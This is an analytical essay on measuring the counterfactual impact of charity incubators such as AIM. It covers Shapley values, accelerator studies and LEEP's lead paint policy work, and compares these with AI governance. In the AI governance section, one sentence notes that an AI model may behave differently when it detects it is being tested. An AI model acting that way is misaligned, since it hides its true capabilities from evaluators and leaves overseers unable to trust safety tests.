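Suppose a charity would not have existed if its founders, its seed donors or the incubator had been missing. Each of the three can truthfully claim the whole charity as its counterfactual impact. If they all do so in their annual reports, a reader who adds up the reports will count the charity three times.

Savoie has warned that effective altruist organizations overstate their combined results in this way. An essay in response, *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, argues that the individual claims are correct but shouldn't be added up. In its example, Victoria hears about effective altruism through Giving What We Can and donates $1 million to charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. If she needed both organizations to give effectively, then she and the two organizations each have a counterfactual impact of $1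 million, and their combined impact is also $1 million. The separate figures can't be added because each is based on a different scenario, in which only one of the three is missing.

This is logically right, but correct individual claims can still lead to bad decisions. For example, an incubator might spend $250,000 on a charity that will do $500,000 of good, while seed donors give $144,000 and the founders give up other work worth $200,000. Each party compares the full $500,000 with its own cost and sees a large gain. Together they have given up $594,000, which is more than the good the charity will do, so it should not have started.

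In reply to a similar example, the essay's author argued that people who calculate their counterfactual impact properly have a reason to coordinate, since they would see that changing plans together does more good. A commenter accepted this in theory but thought that organizations don't calculate their impact that way in practice. The commenter's point seems more important for CE, whose founders, donors and staff make their decisions separately.

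### Splitting the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a joint result among the parties so that their shares add up to the total. Each party's share is the amount it adds to the result when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose that a charity is worth 100 with its founders, its incubator and its donors all on board. Without the incubator, the founders and donors would have managed a charity worth 60. No other pair, and no party alone, could have achieved anything. There are six possible orders:

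| Order of joining | Founders add | Incubator adds | Donors add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, incubator, donors | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Founders, donors, incubator | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Incubator, founders, donors | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Incubator, donors, founders | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Donors, founders, incubator | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Donors, incubator, founders | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

The counterfactual impacts of the founders (100), the incubator (40) and the donors (100) add up to 240. The Shapley values add up to 100, apart from rounding. The incubator's share falls from 40 to 13.3 because it adds 40 only when it joins last, in two of the six possible orders. If the founders and donors could have done nothing without the incubator, each party would get a third.

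*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommended Shapley values to effective altruists, partly because they work even when counterfactual impact gives too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither had any counterfactual impact on its existence, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. It also gives more credit to people and organizations that are hard to replace. If one organization has a job worth 100 and one suitable applicant, they get 50 each. With three equally good applicants who have nothing else to do, the organization gets 75 and each applicant about 8. AIM says excellent founders are now its scarcest resource, which suggests they deserve a large share of the credit for its charities.

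Sempere also gives an example in which Shapley values lead to a better decision. Twenty people can either join one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each person maximizes counterfactual impact, they all choose the joint project, because each counts the full 100 as their own impact. If they use Shapley values, each gets credit for only 5 from the joint project, so they choose the separate projects and produce 200 in total.

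But the method can also give bad advice. The discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* includes the example of a project that will produce $1 billion of benefits if one more person spends $2. A billion contributions have already gone into it, so that person's share of the credit is about $1. Someone who compared that share with the $2 cost would refuse, and the $1 billion would be lost. One commenter answered that a proper calculation would subtract what all the others could have done instead. That might fix the example, but once the others have committed, it is much simpler to ask what the next $2 will change.

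The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and gets another 500,000 vaccinated, much as Suvita tries to do. The charity's counterfactual cost is 20 cents per vaccination. If it shares the credit for those extra vaccinations equally with the government, the cost is 40 cents. If the government is counted as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the cost rises to $2.20, even though the charity did the same work. CE could likewise be counted as one party, or as a research team, a recruitment team and a training program.

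Shapley values also need more guesses than the formula above. With three parties, someone has to estimate what each would have achieved alone and what each pair would have achieved without the third. A donor deciding whether to give AIM another $100,000 should therefore probably estimate the gift's counterfactual impact and check that the other parties aren't giving up more than they gain. Shapley values are more useful for adding up past results, for example when a foundation that has funded AIM, its charities and GiveWell wants to know what its grants achieved in total.

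### When one or two charities do most of the good

AIM expects a few big successes to make up for many failures, and Charity Entrepreneurship cites LEEP, the lead paint charity, as an example of such a success when it recruits seed donors. If a few charities account for most of the impact, most of AIM's credit depends on what would have happened in those cases without AIM.

Suppose, ignoring displaced work and money, that 50 incubated charities do 100 units of good in total and one of them does 60. If each of the other 49 had a 50% chance of not existing without the incubator, the incubator can claim 20 of their 40 units. The most successful charity adds 54 units if it had a 90% chance of not existing otherwise, for a total of 74, but only 12 if that chance was 20%, for a total of 32.

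A survey of all the founders would barely detect the difference, because the average chance across the 50 charities would be 50.8% in one case and 49.4% in the other. AIM would learn more from a careful history of LEEP, including what its founders were planning before they applied and who else was considering work on lead paint.

It's hard to say whether big successes owe more or less to the incubator than smaller ones do. The strongest founders are the most likely to have started something without help, which would reduce the incubator's credit. On the other hand, the best ideas may be ones that almost nobody else had noticed, which would increase it. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that very few people were working on lead exposure when AIM first looked into it, and that LEEP has since helped to publicize the problem. So AIM plausibly at least made the work start earlier. If another group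 would have done the same work five years later, AIM can claim five years of protection for the children concerned, which could still be worth more than all its smaller charities put together.

An AI safety incubator that copied CE's model and launched ten organizations would face the same difficulty with less data. Its donors might have to judge it by a single organization and that organization's own account of whether it needed the incubator's help.

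### Is founding a charity worth $200,000 a year?

Charity Entrepreneurship shows no calculation behind its claim that founding a charity is worth about as much as donating $200,000 a year. Most of its charities have two founders, so the average charity would have to add as much good each year as $400,000 given to the best charities. The average charity raises about $375,000, so each dollar it spends would have to add as much good as about $1.07 given to the best charities, on top of what that dollar would have done elsewhere.

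How good the charity needs to be depends on what its donors' money would otherwise have achieved. If the money would have achieved nothing, the charity has to be slightly better than GiveWell's top charities. It has to be almost 1.6 times as good as them if the money would have done half as much good as it does there, and about twice as good if the money would have gone to the top charities.

CE's earlier reasoning implies a lower figure. The 2018 essay considers a charity 1.5 times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which GiveWell has long recommended, and correctly counts only the extra 50% as the gain when donations move from AMF to the new charity. If the new charity receives $375,000 a year this way, the gain is about $188,000, or $94,000 per founder. It would have to attract $800,000 a year to justify the claim.

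Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) once expected its charities to become much larger than they have. An early CE calculation started from the average of $8.3 million a year that each of GiveWell's four top charities received between 2011 and 2015, and assumed a 15% chance of founding another. That gives an expected $1.2 million a year, more than three times what the average CE charity has raised. Even if CE had founded a top charity, much of the money would have come from donors who already supported the other top charities.

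A few very cost-effective charities could make the claim hold. At 59 times cash, the figure AIM derived from LEEP's own estimate, LEEP would be about six times as good as a typical program at 10 times cash. If a tenth of the money raised by CE's charities were that effective, and the rest did 60% as much good as it would at GiveWell's top charities, the average would be 1.14 times as good as the top charities. That would support a figure of $214,000 per founder if the money would otherwise have achieved nothing, or $89,000 if it would have done two-thirds as much good as at the top charities.

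So $200,000 a year looks too high for the average founder, unless the big successes are even better than LEEP's estimate suggests or most of the money comes from donors who would otherwise have done little good with it. The $380,000 that AIM has given elsewhere is even harder to justify. Applicants should also subtract the good they could do in another job. Someone who would otherwise do $75,000 of good a year would add only $14,000 a year by founding a charity worth $89,000 a year, and most founders would add less, because the rare successes raise the average.

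## What comparison-group studies say about incubators

Charity Entrepreneurship (CE) reported that its first formal program, which had 13 participants in 2019, led to "around five counterfactual new charities". That seems to be every charity the program launched, so CE appears to have assumed that none of them would have existed otherwise. CE could replace some of this guesswork with data by tracking the applicants it rejects.

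Until CE does that, studies of business programs are the nearest substitute. The most convincing ones use a lottery, or compare applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed. Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones would exaggerate a program's effect, because programs pick the people they expect to do best.

### Is money enough?

YouWiN!, a business plan competition run by the Nigerian government, gave 1,200 young entrepreneurs about $50,000 each. The highest-scoring plans won automatically, and a lottery among the remaining semifinalists decided the other winners. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie 2017) compared 729 lottery winners with 1,112 losers.

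Among applicants who wanted to start a new firm, 54% of those who lost were running a business three years after applying. Winning raised that share by 37 percentage points and raised the share with at least ten workers from 11% to 34%. Five years after applying, during a recession, winners were still 24 percentage points more likely to be running a business, but McKenzie found no clear difference in average profits.

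The grant itself seems to explain these results. The winners bought more equipment and hired more people than the losers, but they didn't end up with more mentors, business contacts or self-confidence. Both groups had taken the same four-day course on business plans, so the lottery can't show whether the course helped.

Comparing the winners with the losers also gives an estimate of how much of the winners' success was due to the grants. If winning stopped nobody from running a business, about 59% of the winners who had one after three years would have had one without the grant. The grants therefore account for about 41% of the winners' firms, but for about 58% of the jobs in them, because the losers' firms were smaller on average. AIM has no such estimates for its charities.

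Cash seems to have made less difference in Chile. Start-Up Chile, a government-funded accelerator, gave about 100 startups per round roughly $40,000 each and a shared office. Because it chose them mainly by ranking, *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) could compare startups just above and just below the cutoff. Across all 3,258 applicants, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than non-participants to raise money afterwards. Near the cutoff, participation had no clear effect on fundraising, staff or survival. The overall gap may exist only because the program picked better startups.

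The Chilean result is too imprecise to prove that cash was useless. Ranking above the cutoff made a startup only about 16 percentage points more likely to take part, and the estimated effects changed in size and even direction depending on the statistical model. Applicants in Chile and Nigeria also had different needs. In Chile, 26% had raised money before they applied, while in Nigeria fewer than 3% of losing applicants who wanted to start a firm got a formal loan in any given year, and fewer than 3% got outside investment.

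New charities probably have more in common with the Nigerian firms, since most CE founders arrive without an organization or a funder. But the effect of seed money may fade sooner for a charity, because it spends the grant on salaries and services and then has to raise more, while a firm can use its grant to buy a machine and then cover its costs from sales.

### Training and reputation

Start-Up Chile offered extra training to about a fifth of the participants who competed for it. Those selected had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and had to account for their progress. Startups that scored at least 3.6 in a pitch to judges were about 52 percentage points more likely to get a place. Among startups that scored near 3.6, adding the training to the cash and office space raised the chance of getting more funding by 21 percentage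 points and doubled the average number of staff from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no clear effect on survival.

These results come from only 276 competitors, of whom 59 received the training. Two of the six main results were only weakly significant, and removing a single startup is enough to make them statistically insignificant. The program also advertised the trained startups on its website and introduced them to prominent visitors, so reputation could explain part of the effect. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

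Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2019), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, tried to separate the effect of learning from the effect of reputation. They compared 45 startups that got into four cohorts at leading American accelerators with 217 that almost did. The choices were close, and one director recalled a meeting that lasted seven and a half hours. In three of the four cohorts, participants raised 47% to 171% more money over the next two to three years. The fourth showed no clear effect on fundraising, and its participants' web traffic was a third lower.

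Startups with an experienced founder gained more from accelerators than other startups did. If investors were mostly relying on an accelerator's reputation, these startups should have gained less, because investors already knew more about them. The researchers concluded from this and about 70 interviews that participants benefited mainly from intensive advice from many people in a short time.

The comparison is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because finalists whose founders had raised venture capital before had a 69% chance of taking part, compared with 14% for the others. Hallen and colleagues adjusted for this and other recorded differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything the directors had noticed in interviews.

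Reputation probably matters more for charities than for these startups, because it matters most when donors or investors have little other evidence, and a one-year-old charity has no sales to show them. Savoie has noticed that some funders prefer AIM's charities. That preference helps the charities raise money but doesn't make them better at helping people.

Well-known accelerators may also be unusually good. In *Beyond Demo Day*, Baek and Hegde (2026) estimated the effects of 329 American accelerators using data on about 750,000 startups. They adapted a method education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' progress, and accounted for better startups tending to join better accelerators. They found that most accelerators left startups worse off than if they had joined none, while a few produced large gains. The good ones also led weak startups to close sooner, which fits Kagel's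 view that a high closure rate can be healthy.

A study this large has to rely on recorded data to account for differences between founders, although Baek and Hegde also checked their estimates against one accelerator's own applicant records. Given their results, a new incubator that copies CE's format could easily have no effect or a harmful one, even if CE itself works very well.

### Can programs recognize good founders?

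McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* found no correlation between the scores that judges in Nigeria gave business plans and the firms' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Machine learning did no better than simple models. A few basic characteristics had some predictive power. According to a World Bank blog post about the research, men in their thirties who did well on a puzzle-based reasoning test were more likely to succeed. In Chile, too, pitch scores did little to predict how startups would later perform.

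AIM calls its selection process highly predictive, and it does collect more information than the Nigerian judges, who spent 30 to 45 minutes on a typical plan. Both studies covered only people who had passed earlier rounds, so the judges may still have been able to reject hopeless applicants. But AIM also makes its final decisions about people who have passed several rounds. If AIM can't rank them any better than these judges could, it loses some good founders when it leaves places empty.

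Founders' experience may matter more than AIM once thought. In a study of 6,723 startups and 281 accelerators, summarized by Strategic Management Explorer, founders with a lot of relevant knowledge and experience gained far more from acceleration than others did. This gives some support to AIM's new track for specialists. But that experience helped people run businesses, and it may not help as much with persuading a health ministry.

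### Programs with a social aim

The experiment closest to CE's model tested a six-month program that trained young people in social entrepreneurship for about €12,000 each. Åstebro and Hoos (2016), in *The Effects of a Training Program to Encourage Social Entrepreneurship*, randomly assigned 50 applicants to the program and compared them with 50 similar people who didn't get a place. They found no robust effect on participants' skills, plans or the progress of their ventures. With only 100 people, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

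The organizers then changed the course to emphasize the "lean startup" approach, in which founders test cheap early versions of a product on customers. Innovation Growth Lab's *Does social entrepreneurship training work?* reports that the second round had a large effect on participants' entrepreneurial activity that was still visible three years later. Neither round made participants more interested or active in social causes. Training can apparently teach people to start ventures but not to care about doing good, so CE is probably right to select people for their focus on impact and to supply the idea itself.

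A larger study, *Are we accelerating equity investment into impact-oriented ventures?*, matched accepted and rejected applicants among 1,647 entrepreneurs who applied to 77 accelerators with a social purpose. Participants attracted significantly more outside investment in the first year. This result is less relevant to CE, because charities can't sell shares and an investment doesn't show that a venture has helped anyone.

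### A study CE could run

CE would first have to decide what to measure. Charities make no profit, and surviving for a year means little when a seed grant has paid for that year. Later fundraising is a better measure, but it partly reflects AIM's reputation. Ideally, outside evaluators would estimate how much good each person was doing after about four years. They would have to include people who never founded anything, since a rejected applicant may be doing excellent work in another job.

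The most reliable design would use a lottery for borderline applicants:

1. Before making any offers, AIM's staff sort the finalists into clear acceptances, clear rejections and borderline cases.
2. A lottery decides which of the borderline applicants get a place.
3. Researchers follow the lottery's winners and losers for at least four years.
4. They compare the two groups as the lottery created them, including winners who drop out and losers who found a charity elsewhere.

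AIM might well refuse, because it would have to admit people it doubts, and they would take up other participants' time during co-founder matching. It could instead compare applicants just above and below a fixed score, as in Chile, but that would need an even larger sample. Either design would measure the effect only on borderline applicants, and the strongest founders might gain more or less than they do.

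The main difficulty is the number of participants. CE usually has 10 to 15 per cohort, according to Charity Entrepreneurship. If *p* is the share of participants who achieve some result and *c* is the share in the comparison group, each group needs roughly this many people:

**n = 7.85 × [2p(1 − p) + c(1 − c)] ÷ (p − c)²**

The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 2 is needed because two co-founders of the same charity provide only about as much information as one independent person. The shares in the table are guesses, except for the 60%, which is close to what AIM's figures imply if 85% of participants get funded and 75% of the charities survive.

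| Result after three or four years | Comparison group | Participants | People needed per group | Cohorts if a lottery fills all 15 places | Cohorts if it fills 4 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a charity they founded | 20% | 60% | 32 | 3 | 8 |
| Does as much good as the founder of a leading charity, in any job | 10% | 25% | 163 | 11 | 41 |
| Founded one of the rare big successes | 1% | 4% | 757 | 51 | 190 |

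With two or three cohorts a year and four lottery places in each, CE would need three or four years of recruitment and three more of waiting to find out whether the program leads people to found charities. To find out whether participants do more good, it would have to recruit for 14 to 20 years and then wait another four. Following more rejected applicants wouldn't help much, because even with an unlimited number of them, the second row would still require about 131 participants. No feasible study could show whether CE produces more of the rare big successes its strategy depends on.

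The program would also change during the study. For September 2026, AIM was open to specialists founding a charity alone or with another specialist, according to its EA Forum post, and the 2027 animal cohort will follow the new "frontier problem" format. A 20-year study would average the effects of several different programs.

A cheaper study could start now. Hallen and colleagues got lists of near-miss applicants from accelerators, some of which had to search old emails for them, and then tracked the startups through public sources without contacting the founders. AIM could do the same for everyone who has reached its final stage since 2019, including the roughly 100 people who founded a charity through CE. It could probably find out within a few months how many rejected finalists founded a charity anyway, though the study couldn't fully separate the program's effect from AIM's skill at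 choosing people.

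## Incubated policy charities and what AI governance groups can learn from them

Studies of founders can't show whether CE produces more of the rare big successes. But the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) tries to get lead out of paint, so researchers can check its results with laboratory tests of the paint on sale. LEEP's work also resembles AI governance, since it asks governments to write or enforce rules and then helps companies follow them.

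### A rule that nobody enforced

Lucia Coulter and Jack Rafferty started LEEP in September 2020 with a $60,000 seed grant. They planned to spend the first year on one country and hoped its government would agree to act by the end of that year. They chose Malawi and flew there in October. According to LEEP (2021), they found that the Malawi Bureau of Standards already had a mandatory standard against lead in paint.

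The founders and two environmental scientists from the University of Malawi tested the main paint brands. Of the solvent-based paints, 57% contained more than 90 parts per million (ppm) of lead, the limit the WHO and the UN Environment Programme recommend. The Bureau's director of testing explained that it had never checked for lead because officials thought manufacturers had stopped using it long ago. In January 2021 the Bureau promised to start checking for lead in its twice-yearly paint tests, and in April it confirmed it was going ahead.

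Charity Entrepreneurship describes Malawi's promise as LEEP's first policy change, after eight months of operation, though Malawi agreed to enforce an existing law rather than pass a new one. The promise came within three months of LEEP's first approach, when the founders had expected to need one to two years.

LEEP spent $73,292 in its first year, including about $17,000 on travel, paint and laboratory tests. It reported only nine meetings with officials. The Center for Effective Aid Policy, the CE charity that closed in 2024, had plenty of access to politicians but achieved little. LEEP's founders had an advantage because they brought officials a new fact about a rule the officials had already accepted. Their contacts in Malawi's government confirmed that data from the country itself was the main reason the government acted.

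The founders also contacted the four local manufacturers. Lead-free yellow and red pigments usually cost more, so a company that switches first may lose customers to its competitors. LEEP offered free advice from a paint technologist and a list of suppliers, and the manufacturers became more interested once the Bureau had set a date for phasing out lead. LEEP also found that officials are more willing to regulate an industry if someone is helping it comply. The team learned from its visits that a company's manager may not know that its paint contains lead, but the chemist who designs the paint very likely does.

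Enforcement requires regular testing, and many governments can't do it. The equipment costs $30,000 to $50,000 and needs trained technicians. The American laboratory that LEEP uses charges $27 per sample, so LEEP offers to pay for tests there for a while.

### From one country to fifty

LEEP works in many countries at once because governments take months between steps, and its staff can work elsewhere while they wait. It had programs in nine countries by mid-2022 and 40 by the end of 2025. It drops countries that don't need its help, such as Botswana, where every paint sample contained less than 100 ppm of lead. In Madagascar, officials had been pushing for a law since 2018 and mainly lacked data, which LEEP paid for.

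LEEP's budget has grown even faster. Its *2025 in Review* (2026) reports spending of $4.9 million, three times as much as in 2024, and a staff that grew from 18 to 43 in a year. Donors gave it $12.7 million in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the $68 million that all of CE's charities had raised by September 2026.

Seven countries had adopted new lead paint rules with LEEP's help by the end of 2025, five of them that year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo followed in March 2026, eight months after LEEP began its first paint study there. LEEP's *New Research Drives Regulatory Action in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* lists publication in the official gazette as the next step. As of November 2026, LEEP counts eight countries with new rules and works in more than 50.

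Far fewer countries have gone on to enforce their rules or sharply reduce lead paint's share of the market. LEEP's *2025 paint program metrics by country* (2026) lists 42 programs. Three governments had reported enforcing a limit, and repeat tests in three countries had shown that lead paint's market share had fallen by more than half, but no country had reached a fall of 80%. Twelve of the countries already had a rule when LEEP arrived, so, as in Malawi, a rule alone had not been enough. LEEP has also found progress slower and less certain in richer countries such as Indonesia, Viet Nam and Türkiye, where the bureaucracy is more complex.

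### Did the paint change?

In September 2023, LEEP and the Bureau of Standards bought 20 cans of paint in the Malawian city of Blantyre. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* estimates that the market share of brands selling lead paint had fallen from 67% in 2021 to 24%. The whole decline came from one company, Rainbow, which had about 45% of the market and had replaced its lead ingredients. Several smaller brands hadn't replaced theirs, and the lead content of one brand's yellow paint had risen from 760 ppm to 9,600 ppm.

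Later tests in Malawi are harder to interpret. Brands over the recommended limit made up 35% of the market in 2024 and 48% in 2025, twice the share that had contained detectable lead in 2023. But brands that still use lead ingredients now make up only 4% of the market, down from 89% in 2021. (LEEP first put the 2021 figure at 67%, and the difference probably comes from new estimates of market shares.) Contamination puts two large manufacturers' paint 10 to 100 ppm over the limit, whereas in 2021 lead paint was often thousands of ppm over.

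The fall from thousands to tens matters most for children's health, so LEEP has good reason to call this progress. By the legal standard, though, Malawi is getting worse. LEEP still lists it among the countries where lead paint's market share has more than halved, but a fall from 89% to 48% is a reduction of only 46%. The listing presumably dates from 2024.

Pakistan matters more because it is much larger. LEEP's *Pakistan Follow-up Paint Study Results* (2025) reports that lead paint fell from 88% of the market in 2021 to 41%. Twenty brands that used to sell paint with high lead levels, including eight of the largest, no longer had detectable lead in the samples.

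The 41% is uncertain for two reasons. First, informal manufacturers account for 34 of the 41 percentage points, and the researchers assumed, without testing, that all of their paint contains lead. Second, the figure improved after the main round of testing. LEEP's *2024 in Review* describes a fall to 58% in an unnamed country of over 200 million people, almost certainly Pakistan. LEEP and the Pakistani regulator then bought more cans, up to September 2025, from manufacturers that had changed their recipes. Retesting this way detects brands that stop using lead but could miss any that start again.

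The same data look less favorable when counted by brand. The journalist Umer Zaib points out in *Pakistan sees sharp drop in lead paint* that 59 of the 84 brands tested (70%) were still over the legal limit, compared with 81% in 2021. Both counts are correct, but market share is the better guide to how many children benefit, because most households buy from the big brands.

Zaib also doubts whether Pakistan could keep this up without LEEP. In 2022 a laboratory in Lahore reported no lead in samples that a researcher had spiked with it. Three local laboratories have since passed accuracy checks, and the regulator has sent notices to 37 brands.

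None of these tests can separate the effect of the rules from the effect of LEEP's help to manufacturers. In Zimbabwe, a major manufacturer switched before the government had adopted any rule. The tests also measure lead in paint, not in children's blood. In a presentation on Malawi, Zimba still describes lead exposure there as a pressing issue and lists contaminated soil, water, mines and battery recycling sites among the sources.

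### How to estimate credit for a law

A charity that helps to bring in a law can't claim everything the law achieves, because the government might have acted later anyway and some companies will ignore the law. A simple version of the calculation is:

**Credit = H × p × (C₁ − C₀)**

- H is the harm that full compliance would prevent in one year.
- p is the chance that the charity's work leads to the rule, or to its enforcement.
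- C₁ is the amount of compliance with the charity's work, in years of full compliance. Two years at 50% count as one.
- C₀ is the same figure without the charity's work.

For Malawi, LEEP (2021) set p at 80% and assumed that enforcement would start after one year instead of nine. Compliance would be 25% in the first year of enforcement and 50% in the second, then rise by four percentage points a year to 100%. Over 20 years, this gives the equivalent of about 15.9 years of full compliance with LEEP and 8.0 without it. Multiplying the 7.9-year difference by 80% gives LEEP credit for 6.3 years. If compliance stayed at 50% from the second year on, the credit would be 3.2 years.

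In its full model, LEEP also assumes that people repaint their homes about once every 50 years. In January 2022, LEEP used this model to estimate that the Malawi program would protect 215,000 children over 20 years and avert 43,000 DALY-equivalents, a unit that combines lost health with lost income, at a cost of $14 per DALY-equivalent. About 80% of the estimated benefit came from higher earnings.

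| Assumption | LEEP's value | Alternatives | Cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of children's lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% | 5% or 35% | $48 or $7 |
| Yearly discount on future costs and benefits | 4% | 7.5% | $34 |
| Years by which LEEP brought enforcement forward | 8 | 4 or 12 | $21 or $12 |
| Compliance in the second year | 50% | 25% | $17 |

LEEP calls the eight years "a guess," but the result depends more on how much of children's lead exposure comes from paint. LEEP had no data on that from any poor country. It started from an American estimate of 70% and reduced it to 20%.

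The eight years may even be cautious for countries that had no rule. In May 2020, 75 countries, or 39%, had binding limits, according to WHO's *Global progress toward eliminating lead paint* (2020). LEEP now says that about half of all countries have no limit, so roughly 20 have adopted one since May 2020, eight of them with LEEP's help. That means about a dozen of the other 110 or so countries that had no limit adopted one without LEEP in six and a half years, or less than 2% a year. At that rate, most countries would wait decades. But LEEP looks for governments willing to act, and some, like Madagascar's, might have acted sooner than average without its help.

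Other estimates of LEEP's cost-effectiveness vary widely, partly because they measure different outcomes. Founders Pledge first estimated that protecting one child costs $1, then raised the estimate to $1.66 in *Lead Exposure Elimination Project* (August 2023). LEEP's Malawi figures imply about $2.70. In 2024, LEEP estimated that averting a DALY-equivalent across 13 countries costs $4.49, with a 90% range of $0.78 to $12.93, and called the model "mostly predictive".

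That model implies a cost of about 9 cents per child protected. It counts everyone who would have grown up in a home with lead paint, while the Malawi model counted only children with lead poisoning. Protecting a child is worth about 0.2 DALY-equivalents in the Malawi model and 0.02 in the newer one, which also runs to 2100 and discounts distant benefits heavily. So the number of children protected is a poor guide to how much good LEEP does.

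LEEP now says its first 40 programs are on track to protect more than 100 million children over the next 35 years. In its 2025 review, it gave a figure of 97.8 million "if programs succeed", and attributed about 8.5 million of that to changes it had already measured in Malawi and Pakistan. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* estimates that doubling the speed at which all such countries ban lead paint would protect 31 to 101 million children over 100 years. LEEP's figure is at the top of that range in about a third of the time, which suggests it is optimistic. LEEP's forecast of 2.7 million DALYs averted across all its work is more useful because it allows for the chance that programs fail.

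LEEP's cost-effectiveness estimates also leave out what its donors and staff would otherwise have done. Including this would probably not change the conclusion that LEEP is cost-effective, because its estimated costs are so low, but it could for a policy charity that is less clearly cost-effective.

### Forecasts from newer charities

AIM's newer policy charities have some of the lowest forecasts of any CE charities. The table compares the forecasts in Charity Entrepreneurship's 2025 report with estimates that charities made after they started work.

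| Charity | Estimated cost per DALY | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Development Innovation | under $4 | Forecast at launch |
| LEEP, 13 countries | $4.49 | Mostly forecasts, after some results |
| Radius | $8 | Forecast at launch |
| LABRI, which works on rules for recycling lead batteries | $12 | Forecast at launch |
| LEEP, Malawi only | $14 | Model made after the government's promise |
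| Concentric Policies | $192 | The charity's estimate after a policy win |

Concentric Policies promotes measures against tobacco and alcohol. In 2024 it helped stop an executive order in Liberia that would have cut the taxes on both, according to Ambitious Impact (AIM). The estimated cost of $192 per DALY covers only the alcohol tax, so the true cost should be lower. The estimate is 16 times LABRI's forecast and about twice the $100 that AIM was aiming for in 2022, but by LEEP's conversion, work at that cost would still be roughly four times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

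CE estimated that the Center for Effective Aid Policy would be 30 to 90 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By the same conversion, that is about $9 to $28 per DALY, in the same range as Radius and LABRI. The center closed within two years. The forecast may still have been right, since a policy charity can have a high expected value and still usually fail. By AIM's own assumptions, LABRI has roughly an even chance of changing nothing.

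CE said in 2023 that its average charity could keep getting better even if more charities closed, as long as more also had large successes, especially in policy. That could well be true, but donors can't judge it from the forecasts. They would need to know how many of AIM's policy charities have changed a policy, how long each took, and whether anyone followed the new rules. LEEP publishes this for its own programs by country, and AIM could do the same for all its policy charities.

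### Would lead paint's advantages carry over to AI?

LEEP's founders thought in 2021 that some of their early success was specific to lead paint. Governments and manufacturers could afford limits on lead in paint, the evidence of harm was strong, and many countries had already adopted limits with the WHO's support. According to the Borgen Project, no significant lobby opposes these limits in almost all countries. LEEP could also repeat its work in dozens of countries that had no limits. AI governance groups have few of these advantages.

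The biggest difference between lead paint charities and AI governance groups is in what they can measure. Any competent laboratory can test paint for lead, and doctors agree on what lead does to children. Researchers also test AI models for dangerous abilities, but experts disagree about what the results imply, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it's being tested. The disasters that worry AI safety researchers most haven't happened, so nobody can count how many a rule prevents. A governance group can measure narrower things, such as whether a company has published a safety plan, but a plan doesn't show that the company's models are safe.

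An AI governance group also has no equivalent of the 90 ppm limit. LEEP could show officials a number that the WHO and the UN Environment Programme recommended, and which will probably still be right in 20 years. AI laws are too new for anyone to know which work, and a threshold based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it can become outdated within a few years.

How much opposition an AI governance group faces depends on the measure it proposes. The leading AI companies are rich, employ many lobbyists and can tell governments that strict rules would hand the lead to another country, an argument that none of Malawi's four paint manufacturers could make. But governance groups don't always face strong opposition, as the US House showed in January 2026 when it voted for AI chip controls by a wide margin. Measures also differ in how much they cost companies. Publishing a plan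 or paying an auditor costs a large AI company very little, while delaying a new model by six months could cost it a great deal. New groups could start with measures that cost companies little, as long as they don't assume that these lead to the expensive ones.

LEEP grew by repeating its program in 50 countries. AI governance groups mostly can't do the same, even though most countries have no binding rules for the most advanced AI. Malawi's children live with paint that Malawian companies make, so a Malawian rule protects them. But only a few countries have companies that build the most advanced AI models, so a limit on training such models in Malawi would change almost nothing. The advantage of this concentration is that a rule covering five or six AI companies would reach most of the work that matters. LEEP benefited from a similar concentration in Malawi, where it cut lead paint's market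 share by about 43 percentage points largely by persuading one company.

AI policy also moves much faster. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026 the White House said six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027. A group that already knew how to audit an AI company could be useful during those two months, but AIM's usual process would be too slow to create one. AIM started the research that led to LABRI in August 2024, and the next cohort didn't finish until April 2025.

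An incubator for AI governance should therefore probably choose founders who know a policy area well and let them change their plan, instead of giving them a fully researched idea. The incubator would then have less of the discipline that CE gets from comparing hundreds of ideas before anyone is attached to one.

### The nonprofits behind California's AI laws

The closest parallel to LEEP's work with governments may be in California, where a nonprofit can sponsor a bill. Sponsors typically propose the bill, help draft it and argue for it in the legislature. The advocacy group Encode and two other nonprofits sponsored Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024 despite opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

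Encode and two other groups then sponsored a milder bill, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. So small nonprofits can help pass an AI law even when powerful companies oppose it, and a failed bill can make it easier to pass a later one.

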